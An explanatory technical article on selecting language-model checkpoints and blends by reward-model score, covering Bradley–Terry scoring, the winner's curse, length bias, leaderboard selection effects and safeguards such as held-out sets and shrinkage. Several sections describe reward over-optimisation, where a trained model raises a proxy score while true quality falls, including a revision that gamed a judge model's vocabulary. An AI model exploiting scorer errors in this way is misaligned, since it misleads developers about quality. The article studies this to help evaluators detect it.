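# Choosing model checkpoints and interpolation strengths by reward-model score, and the risk of over-optimising the score

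## How a reward model is used to choose between versions of a model

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on preferences between responses. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for the response's quality. Developers of language models use reward models mostly during training, but also to choose between versions of a model, which may be copies saved during training, runs with different settings, or blends of two finished models. The usual procedure is to have every version respond to the same prompts, score the responses with the reward model, and keep the version with the highest average. This average is a proxy score for true quality, which usually means the preference of the people the model should serve, so the version with the highest average may not be the best one.

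### From base model to preference training

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. For example, when Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, faith-based organisations and a law on internet gambling (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer and then stop. Developers train the base model to reproduce example answers to a set of prompts, and the result is called the SFT model. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step when it built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

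Preference training comes next. Its raw material is comparisons: a labeller sees two or more answers to one prompt and marks which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on the comparisons. The SFT model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights (the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This can carry the model a long way from where it began, so the objective usually includes a penalty for distance:

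$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer from the model $\pi$ in training, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one model's distribution of answers has moved from another's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

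Developers estimate the new model's divergence from the SFT model by sampling answers from the new model and measuring how much more likely it was than the SFT model to write them. The divergence is 0 if the two models are identical. A divergence of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the new model is typically about twice as likely as the SFT model to write the answers sampled from it.

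Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its loss measures how far the probability of each answer has shifted from its value under the SFT model, and training increases the preferred answer's shift relative to the rejected answer's. A developer who has used DPO therefore has to find or train a reward model before scoring any versions.

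### What the reward model's number means

Most reward models are language models with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. Their training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $y_c$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y_r$ the one the labeller rejected, the model sets the probability of that choice at

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

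and training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points the loss is 2.13.

The difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. A single score is meaningless because adding 10 to every score would change neither the probabilities nor the loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the example answers their labellers had written averaged 0.

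Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the constant added to the reward can also differ from prompt to prompt. Replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + c(x)$, for any function $c$ of the prompt alone, leaves every comparison between answers to the same prompt unchanged. A score of 3 for a recipe and 1 for a piece of legal advice is therefore no evidence that the recipe is the better answer. Versions of a model can still be compared by their average scores if they all answer the same prompts, because $c(x)$ then adds the same amount to each average.

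The predictions are also often wrong. In *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), reward models trained on three preference datasets picked the preferred answer in 61.5%, 70% and 80% of evaluation pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

### Where the versions come from

Checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, are the most common source of candidates. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, saved one every 25 steps and one at the end, which gave 10, 11 or 31 candidates depending on the length of the run. Across the 75 runs they studied, most of them on mathematics, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points. Developers can also repeat the training with a different learning rate, $\beta$ or amount of preference data, but each version requires a new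 run.

Blends cost almost nothing. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the SFT model and $\theta_1$ for those of the preference-trained model. Then

$$\theta(\gamma) = \theta_0 + \gamma(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

gives a new model for every value of $\gamma$, with the operation applied to each weight separately. If some weight is 0.10 in the SFT model and 0.14 after preference training, $\gamma = 0.5$ makes it 0.12 and $\gamma = 1.5$ makes it 0.16. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two models, and $\gamma$ is then the interpolation strength. Values above 1 extrapolate past the preference-trained model along the same line. The extrapolation strength is $\alpha = \gamma - 1$, so that the same formula reads $\theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$.

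Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, observed that interpolated models usually score somewhere between their two parents, which suggested going beyond the better one. They tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 and let a reward model choose. (Their paper uses the letter gamma for a different quantity.)

### The selection rule

Let the development set contain $n$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, all kept out of training, and let $y_{ik}$ be the answer of version $k$ to prompt $x_i$. The proxy score of version $k$, and the version that the rule keeps, are

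$$S_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i, y_{ik}), \qquad \hat{k} = \arg\max_k S_k$$

Developers who use a development set to choose a version need a separate test set to report results, because the winner's score on the development set tends to overstate its quality. This effect is called selection bias or the winner's curse.

*PragReST* (2026), which trains models to grasp implied meaning, gives a recent example. The training saves a checkpoint at every step. Each checkpoint answers the same fixed sample of prompts, 100 per section, with the randomness in its answers turned off. The judge model that supplied the training reward then scores the answers, each counts as correct if it scores above 0.8, and the checkpoint with the most correct answers wins. (The judge checks correctness, so it is not a preference-trained reward model in the strict sense, but the rule is the same.)

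The following example uses invented scores to illustrate the arithmetic. Version A is an SFT model, version C is the same model after preference training, and version B is a blend of the two.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompt 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

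The rule keeps C, by a margin of 0.10. Adding 5 to all three scores for prompt 3 would raise every average by 1.25 and leave the choice unchanged. But B scores 1.0 higher than C on three of the four prompts, and C wins only because it leads by 3.4 on prompt 3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these differences give a predicted chance that a labeller would prefer B's answer to C's of 73% on each of the three prompts and 3% on prompt 3, or 56% on average. A rule based on predicted wins would therefore keep B. The mean score rewards large margins, but pairwise training does not guarantee that a large margin on one prompt is worth several small ones elsewhere.

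### Why developers select this way

The obvious alternative to using a reward model is to ask people, which is slow and expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that estimating a preference rate accurately takes many labels, and even more when the differences are small, as they often are between neighbouring checkpoints. With 2,500 comparisons, the standard error of a preference rate near 50% is one percentage point, which is barely enough to distinguish 52% from 50%. Testing ten versions against the SFT model at that precision takes 25,000 judgements, and the next batch of checkpoints needs new ones.

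A reward model can score any number of new versions with no expense beyond running it, but that expense still matters when the scorer is a large commercial model that charges for each call. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, reduce it by scoring answers only where the two versions being compared differ. Identical answers to a prompt get the same score, which cancels out in the comparison. On updates of two small models, with answers sampled so that they often matched, skipping identical answers removed 56% and 90% of the scoring that remained after the researchers had stored and reused repeated scores.

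Validation loss takes less work to compute than either. It measures how much probability a version gives to reference answers in held-out data, and it can be a poor guide to preference, as Ouyang and colleagues found with their SFT models. It can also be a poor guide to accuracy. In the runs of Chang and colleagues, picking the checkpoint with the lowest loss gave results 0.76 percentage points worse than keeping the last one. The likely reason is that validation loss is measured on text somebody else wrote, while a reward model scores text the version itself generates. Scoring generated text doesn't guarantee a better choice, though. When Chang and colleagues selected checkpoints by the accuracy of generated answers, they got better results than selecting by loss but could not show a gain over keeping the last checkpoint.

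### Training signal, best-of-n and version selection

Developers can put one reward model to three different uses, and its errors do different amounts of damage in each.

Training with a reward model repeatedly updates the weights to favour answers that score well, including those the reward model overrates. The trained model can end up writing answers quite unlike those in the comparison data.

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ answers to one prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Lambert stresses that this leaves the model's weights unchanged and affects only which answer is chosen. Gao and colleagues use an exact formula for how far this moves the distribution of answers, $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. The distance is 0.64 for 4 answers, 1.8 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000, so it grows much more slowly than $n$.

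Version selection picks one model for all prompts. With ten versions and 1,000 development prompts, it makes one choice among ten, whereas best-of-10 sampling on the same prompts would make 1,000 such choices. An outlying score on one prompt counts for only a thousandth of the average. Selection alone therefore exploits the reward model's errors much less than the other two uses do. However, the candidates may already have been trained against a reward model. If the same reward model is used to choose between them, it will tend to favour the checkpoint that best learned its errors. *PragReST* selects with the training reward on fresh prompts, which guards against memorised prompts but not against this bias. To avoid the bias, Zheng and colleagues chose a reward model that had not been used to train any of their models.

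### Over-optimisation and length bias

Over-optimisation means continuing to raise a proxy score after true quality has stopped rising or started to fall. Lambert describes an example from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They used the first to provide the training signal and the second only for monitoring. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. A developer who picked checkpoints by the first score alone would have kept choosing later ones and seen no sign of a problem.

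Length bias, a scorer's tendency to favour longer answers whatever their quality, is the best-documented error of this kind. Singhal and colleagues ran RLHF on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between long answers to questions, and the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When they sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores within each band, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% for a set of dialogues and 53% for technical questions. Longer answers can be more informative, so the gain that came with length was not all waste. But *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes a model that earned higher rewards primarily by writing more, and human evaluators often disliked the results.

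*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward has correlated with length, independent of content, from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text and exclamation marks among the surface features that can also raise a score.

Reward models can also be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a padded correct answer (477 words) and a wrong answer (184 words). An older reward model did no better than chance at telling the concise correct answer from the wrong one, but usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training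 data to remove the bias towards length, penalised padding so much that they scored some wrong answers above padded correct ones.

The most important property of length bias for version selection is that it does not average out. Random errors on different prompts tend to cancel, but a version that writes longer answers does so on most prompts. Suppose the reward model in the toy case adds 0.5 points per 100 extra tokens, and C's answers are on average 40 tokens longer than B's. C then gets 0.20 points for length alone, twice the margin by which it won. Making the development set ten times larger would not reduce this error.

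## Why the chosen version's score overstates its quality

A version can win a comparison by proxy score because it is good, because the reward model overrates its kind of answer, or because the development set happened to suit it. The proxy score of version $k$ adds these together:

$$S_k = Q_k + B_k + e_k$$

$Q_k$ is the true quality of version $k$ in the reward model's units, meaning the average score a flawless reward model would give it over every prompt users might send. $B_k$ is the systematic error, the average amount by which the real reward model overrates the version on those same prompts, and it is negative if the reward model underrates the version. $e_k$ is sampling noise, which comes from which prompts are in the development set and, if the versions answer with some randomness, which answers they gave.

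If two versions have the same true quality, the one with the larger $B + e$ wins. A worse version can win if its advantage in $B + e$ is larger than its deficit in $Q$. Versions with negative errors rarely win, so the winner's error tends to be positive even when the errors average zero across all versions.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

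The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because chance then determines the choice less often. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation gives a disappointment of 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation and 0.21 when they differ by two. The best option is chosen 73% of the time at the smaller separation and 92% at the larger. Neighbouring checkpoints are often nearly equal in quality, and the curse is worst when options are that close.

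### How large the sampling noise is

Suppose a developer compares five equally good versions on 1,000 prompts, and each version's scores vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of each average is $2/\sqrt{1000} = 0.063$. The largest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.16 on average, so the winner looks about $1.16 \times 0.063 = 0.07$ points better than it is. In general,

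$$\mathbb{E}[e_{\hat{k}}] = \kappa_K \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the per-prompt spread, $n$ the number of prompts, and $\kappa_K$ the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. With $\sigma = 2$ the overstatement is:

| Versions compared | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
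| 50 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Using ten times as many prompts cuts the overstatement by a factor of about three, while going from 5 versions to 50 only doubles it. For very large $K$, $\kappa_K$ is close to $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$, but this approximation is poor for the handful of versions a developer usually compares. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, where the correct value is 1.03.

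Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.07 on every prompt corresponds to a preference rate just under 52%. That lead would be negligible when comparing an SFT model with a well-trained successor, but it could easily exceed the real difference between two checkpoints saved 25 steps apart.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the versions' errors are independent, although the selection rule scores all versions on the same prompts. If the development set contains many prompts that draw low scores whichever version answers them, every average falls together and the ranking doesn't change. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of $\rho$ across prompts, the expected overstatement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, from 0.07 to about 0.04.

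Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how big a lead a model needs on a public leaderboard if its developer privately tried 27 variants and submitted the best. Because the variants are correlated, the required lead is the same as for 5 to 19 independent variants, depending on how similar the 27 are.

They also found that the correlation is easy to overestimate. Their example is five fine-tuned versions of one small model, tested on two benchmarks with 14,042 and 1,319 questions. Pooling all the questions gave a correlation of 0.90, but the versions were compared on the equally weighted mean of the two benchmarks, for which the correlation was only 0.46. The smaller benchmark supplied 91% of the sampling noise in that mean, and the versions agreed much less on its questions. A developer who weights every section of a development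 set equally has the same problem if one section is short.

Noise also leads developers to choose worse versions. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this with small classifiers in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each, and on each one tuned the classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error (the error on slices of the data held back from fitting). On average, that error kept falling throughout the tuning. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps, then began to rise as the tuning started to fit quirks of the sample.

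The same thing happened on real data. One form of the classifier had a single scale setting for all the input features, and a more flexible form had a separate setting for each feature. The flexible form can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a dataset named *heart*, it did better on the selection criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but had a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%). Across 13 datasets, it was significantly better on only one. Noise should harm the choice less when selecting among ten finished checkpoints, because far fewer options can score well by chance than when tuning a dozen continuous settings.

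### The same bias on public leaderboards

The top score on a leaderboard is also the highest of many noisy averages, so it tends to overstate the model's quality. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this overstatement at 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points for the top model on each of 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 models had been scored, two models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

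The bias remains when people replace the scorer. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. If true quality means the preference of these voters, the scores have no systematic error, and the remaining overstatement comes from sampling noise.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In March 2025 they submitted the same checkpoint of Aya-Vision-8B, a model that handles images and text, to the Arena twice, without telling the organisers that the entries were identical. One entry scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving the model. The margins of error were about ±21 points.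 If those are 95% intervals, two identical entries would differ by about 12 points on average by chance, so a gap of 17 is not unusual.

They also entered two different candidates for the final version of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality, so the identical pair measures selection bias more cleanly, though it is only one pair.

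Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer who tests many variants in private and publishes the best. The expected top score rises with the number of variants, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the increase, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Part of the rise reflects real differences in skill among the simulated variants. Developers do this in practice. The researchers counted 27 Meta models in private testing on the Arena in the weeks before Llama 4's release.

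### Systematic error does not average out

More prompts reduce $e$ but leave $B$ where it was. To see how much this matters, suppose that $Q$, $B$ and $e$ vary across versions independently of one another, with normal distributions and standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.06. The best estimate of how far a version's true quality lies above the average is then its lead in proxy score multiplied by a shrinkage factor:

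$$h = \frac{\mathrm{var}(Q)}{\mathrm{var}(Q)+\mathrm{var}(B)+\mathrm{var}(e)} = \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09+0.0036} \approx 0.49$$

About half of any lead in proxy score reflects true quality ($h = 0.49$). With five versions, the winner's proxy score should be about 0.50 points above the average of the five, with 0.24 points coming from true quality, 0.24 from systematic error and 0.01 from noise. An infinitely large development set would remove the noise but raise $h$ only to 0.50. Removing the systematic error instead would raise it to 0.96.

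Selection still helps in this example. The winner is 0.24 better than a version picked at random, and a developer who knew every version's true quality could have gained 0.35. But this depends on the assumption of independence. If $Q$ and $B$ are related, the factor becomes

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{var}(Q)+\mathrm{cov}(Q,B)}{\mathrm{var}(S)}$$

and it turns negative once $\mathrm{cov}(Q,B)$ falls below $-\mathrm{var}(Q)$. Versions with higher scores are then worse on average, and the developer would do better to choose at random.

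### Searching over strengths

Blends of two models are a case where independence fails, because the strength of the blend drives both quality and error. Write $s$ for that strength (the earlier $\gamma$), and measure everything as a gain over the SFT model. Suppose that quality first rises and then falls, while the systematic error grows steadily:

$$Q(s) = as - bs^2, \qquad B(s) = cs$$

with $a$, $b$ and $c$ positive. The linear error is what length bias would produce if answers grew longer in proportion to $s$. For instance, if the reward model adds 0.5 points per 100 extra tokens and full preference training adds 200 tokens, $c$ is 1.

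True quality peaks where its slope $a - 2bs$ is zero, at $s = a/2b$. Ignoring noise, the proxy score is $(a+c)s - bs^2$, which peaks at

$$s_{\text{proxy}} = \frac{a+c}{2b}$$

The search therefore always overshoots the best strength, by $c/2b$. Substituting the proxy's choice into $Q$ gives the true gain:

$$Q(s_{\text{proxy}}) = \frac{a(a+c)}{2b} - \frac{(a+c)^2}{4b} = \frac{a^2-c^2}{4b}$$

The best available gain is $a^2/4b$, so the error costs $c^2/4b$. A small error does little harm, because quality is nearly flat around its peak, but the loss grows with the square of $c$. At $c=a$ the whole gain has gone, and beyond that the chosen blend is worse than the SFT model. The proxy score, meanwhile, shows a gain of $(a+c)^2/4b$, which gets larger as the error does. With $a = 2$ and $b = 2$:

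| Error slope $c$ | Strength chosen | Gain in proxy score | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3.13 | −0.63 |

At $c = 1$, the developer picks a strength of 0.75 instead of 0.50 and gets three quarters of the available gain, but the score is three times the actual gain. At $c = 3$, the developer picks a strength that extrapolates beyond the preference-trained model, which gives the best score in the table and the worst result. Trying more strengths only locates the score's peak more precisely, and that peak is at a different strength from the peak in quality.

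These curves are invented, and real errors may not grow linearly. But Gao and colleagues did measure quality falling while the proxy score still rose. A higher reward score from extrapolation, such as Zheng and colleagues reported, is therefore weak evidence of a better model without a check from another source.

### Which scoring errors do damage

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that the location of an error can matter more than its size. The demonstration is a calculation on a toy model that can produce only five outputs. Two flawed scorers, A and B, rate them:

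| Output | Share of the starting model's answers | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The starting model's true reward averages 0.31. Scorer A is roughly right about the common outputs and badly wrong about the rare ones. Best-of-n sampling with scorer A at first improves true reward, which peaks at 0.68 with 8 samples per prompt. With 100 samples, true reward falls to 0.29 because outputs 4 and 5 appear often enough to be selected, and it approaches 0.10 as the number of samples grows without bound. Scorer B makes its big mistake on the most common output, so true reward never improves and drops to 0.18 with only two samples per prompt.

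Wahi also calculated results for a more restrained method, a stand-in for prompt editing, which can tilt the distribution only in a fixed direction and by a limited amount. The restraint helps with scorer A because the method cannot concentrate on output 5, and the true reward ends at 0.60. With scorer B, the true reward ends at 0.04 while the proxy reward is 0.87. Keeping a blend close to the SFT model therefore offers little protection if the reward model overrates something the SFT model already does often.

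If the scorer adds the same constant to the true reward of every output, it still ranks the outputs correctly, and no amount of selection can make that error harmful. Likewise, when $B_k$ is equal for all versions, the developer still chooses the right version, even though its score is wrong. Only differences in $B$ between versions can mislead the developer's choice. Cawley and Talbot similarly argue, more generally, that a selection criterion with a steady bias and little noise can lead to better choices than an unbiased but noisy one.

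A version can be closer to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, and still have a more overstated score, so this distance is an unreliable way to rank versions by risk. Wahi gives an example in which a starting model produces three outputs equally often. All three are worthless, but the scorer wrongly gives the second a reward of 1, so the starting model's score is 0.33 too high. One new version produces the outputs 70%, 15% and 15% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.280, but it produces the overrated output less often, so the overstatement falls to 0.15. Another version produces them 33%, 40% and 27% of the time. Its divergence is only 0.013, but the overstatement rises to 0.40.

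Distance from the starting model does limit the worst case. If the scorer's error on any single output always lies within a range of width $M$, then the overstatement for a version at KL divergence $d$ can differ from the starting model's by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. This is a tenth of $M$ at a divergence of 0.02, and half of $M$ at 0.5. A cap on the divergence limits how much new systematic error a version can introduce, but it does not identify which of the permitted versions has the most.

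Wahi also reports a case from a working system whose developers selected prompt revisions by a judge model's verdicts. One revision raised the pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% because it used vocabulary that the judge rated highly. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change. The revision would have passed a significance test, because sampling noise cannot produce a jump that large on any reasonable number of cases.

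### Safeguards, and the error each one removes

The simplest safeguard is the separate test set, which removes the selection bias that comes from $e$. In the example with five versions, however, this would lower the winner's apparent lead only from 0.50 to 0.49, while the true lead is 0.24. As Wahi notes, new inputs and new evaluators solve different problems. Exposing a shortcut that works on all prompts requires human judges or a scorer with different errors.

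The data used to test a version must also play no part in choosing it. Cawley and Talbot examined a common practice in which researchers tune settings once on all their data and then estimate performance by cross-validation on the same data. With only two settings to tune, the estimated error was too low on all 13 datasets, by up to 1.2 percentage points.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink the estimates, using Bayesian statistics to combine each one with a prior expectation of how much the options really differ. The factor $h$ above does this. If every version has the same $h$ and the same prior average, shrinking changes the quality the developer should expect from the winner but not which version wins. It can change the choice when some versions' scores are less reliable than others'. Suppose a strongly extrapolated blend leads the average by 0.50 and has $h = 0.49$, while a cautious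 blend leads by 0.40 but its systematic error has a spread of only 0.1, which gives $h = 0.87$. The expected true leads are 0.25 and 0.35, so the cautious blend is the better choice.

The scores alone are not enough to estimate all three spreads. A developer can use them to estimate $\mathrm{var}(e)$, but not to separate $\mathrm{var}(Q)$ from $\mathrm{var}(B)$, because a good version and an overrated one can get the same score. Separating them requires human preference comparisons of at least a few versions. Shrinkage based only on the scores corrects for noise but not for systematic error, which it counts as quality.

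Where noise is the main problem, this kind of correction works well on average. Xu and colleagues use a variant that needs no prior. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of the tasks, find the leader on each sample, and measure how far its score there exceeds its score on all the tasks. They then rescale the average excess to the full number of tasks. To check the method, they picked the leader on half of each benchmark and rescored it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73.

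Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the winning rewrites' measured advantages over their rivals differed from their advantages on held-out questions by an average of 5.0 points. Shrinking the measured advantages reduced this gap to 0.6 points. But the better estimates did not produce better models, and none of the stricter rules they tested for accepting a rewrite reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher.

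Developers usually use a development set more than once. They might use it to choose an SFT checkpoint, then a value of $\beta$, then an interpolation strength, with each choice depending on the ones before. Hu and Tang's experiments reused the same questions for many rounds. The final score exceeded the accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

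Reusing scores can also make a comparison more cautious. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who has picked a checkpoint on one set of prompts and now wants to know whether an updated model improves on it. If the developer keeps the old scores, the update has to beat a score inflated by luck, so false improvements are less likely to pass. Reusing the scores also leaves more of the budget for the new model and can double the number of paired comparisons. Hu and Tang's results are consistent with this effect, since rewrites that replaced an already selected instruction overstated their gains less than Hu and Tang's model predicted for fresh questions. However, the inflated score can also lead the developer to reject real improvements.

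Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much unrestricted reuse of a holdout set can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 random attributes, and labelled every point at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then kept the attributes whose correlation with the label agreed on both sets and built a classifier from the best 500. Its accuracy on the holdout set was above 63%.

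Their solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout. For each quantity the analyst asks about, it compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops returning results. In the experiment with random labels, this kept the analyst from overfitting the holdout.

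A developer could apply the same idea to version selection by using one set of prompts freely and accessing another only through Thresholdout. The scores would need to be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, because the guarantee covers only bounded quantities. Thresholdout would protect only against $e$. If a reward model overrates long answers, it does so on both sets of prompts, so the two averages would agree and the algorithm would return the inflated score.

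## InstructGPT: checkpoints, baselines and a prompt chosen by reward score

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT documents an early case of developers choosing models by reward score. Ouyang and colleagues applied preference training to GPT-3, a base model from 2020, in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters), and compared the result with several baselines. They used reward scores to make four choices, all about the baselines and not InstructGPT itself.

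Two earlier OpenAI projects had also chosen their baselines with care. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained their supervised models for one epoch, or one pass through the example answers. They then had labellers rate summaries written at different temperatures, which control how random the model's word choices are. The best temperature was about 0.6 for the 6-billion-parameter model and 0.3 for the largest.

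In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions using a web browser. They tuned the temperature and number of epochs of their supervised baseline using both human evaluations and reward scores. This tuning alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between the baseline and the model trained by reinforcement learning. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore make preference training look better than it is.

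### The reward model and its data

Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters. One with 175 billion could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable and reinforcement learning with it would have needed much more compute. About 40 contractors supplied the preferences. For each prompt, a contractor ranked 4 to 9 answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

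Customers of OpenAI's API wrote 80% of the 33,207 prompts in the training set, and labellers wrote the rest. Most of the ranked answers came from SFT models, and some came from models trained by reinforcement learning.

The researchers don't say which of their validation sets they used to choose models. The two large ones had 16,185 and 17,887 prompts, but the customer prompts in each came from only about 500 customers, with roughly 30 from each. Prompts from one customer are often alike, so an average score probably had more sampling noise than it would with the same number of independent prompts.

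### What the researchers chose, and how

The table lists the four choices made by reward score, followed by two that the researchers made in other ways.

| Choice | Candidates | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Final SFT models | 5 or 7 learning rates per size, various numbers of epochs | Reward score |
| FLAN baseline | Checkpoints from training at two learning rates | Reward score |
| T0 baseline | Checkpoints from two runs | Reward score |
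| Prefix for GPT-3 | Four prefixes | Reward score |
| Starting models for reinforcement learning | 3 or 5 learning rates per size | Validation loss |
| Final InstructGPT models | Checkpoints from runs at different learning rates | Human ratings |

The researchers trained the SFT models for 16 epochs. Validation loss began to worsen after the first epoch, but they continued because further epochs improved both the reward score and human preference ratings.

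FLAN and T0 are collections of public language datasets whose tasks, such as classification and question answering, are rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, to test whether such data could replace their labellers' work. With FLAN, the reward score levelled off after about 400,000 examples, but they kept the checkpoint at 896,000 because it scored highest. The T0 checkpoint they kept was also trained on 896,000 examples. On a plateau, the top score can easily be a result of selection bias, but choosing the wrong checkpoint there does little harm.

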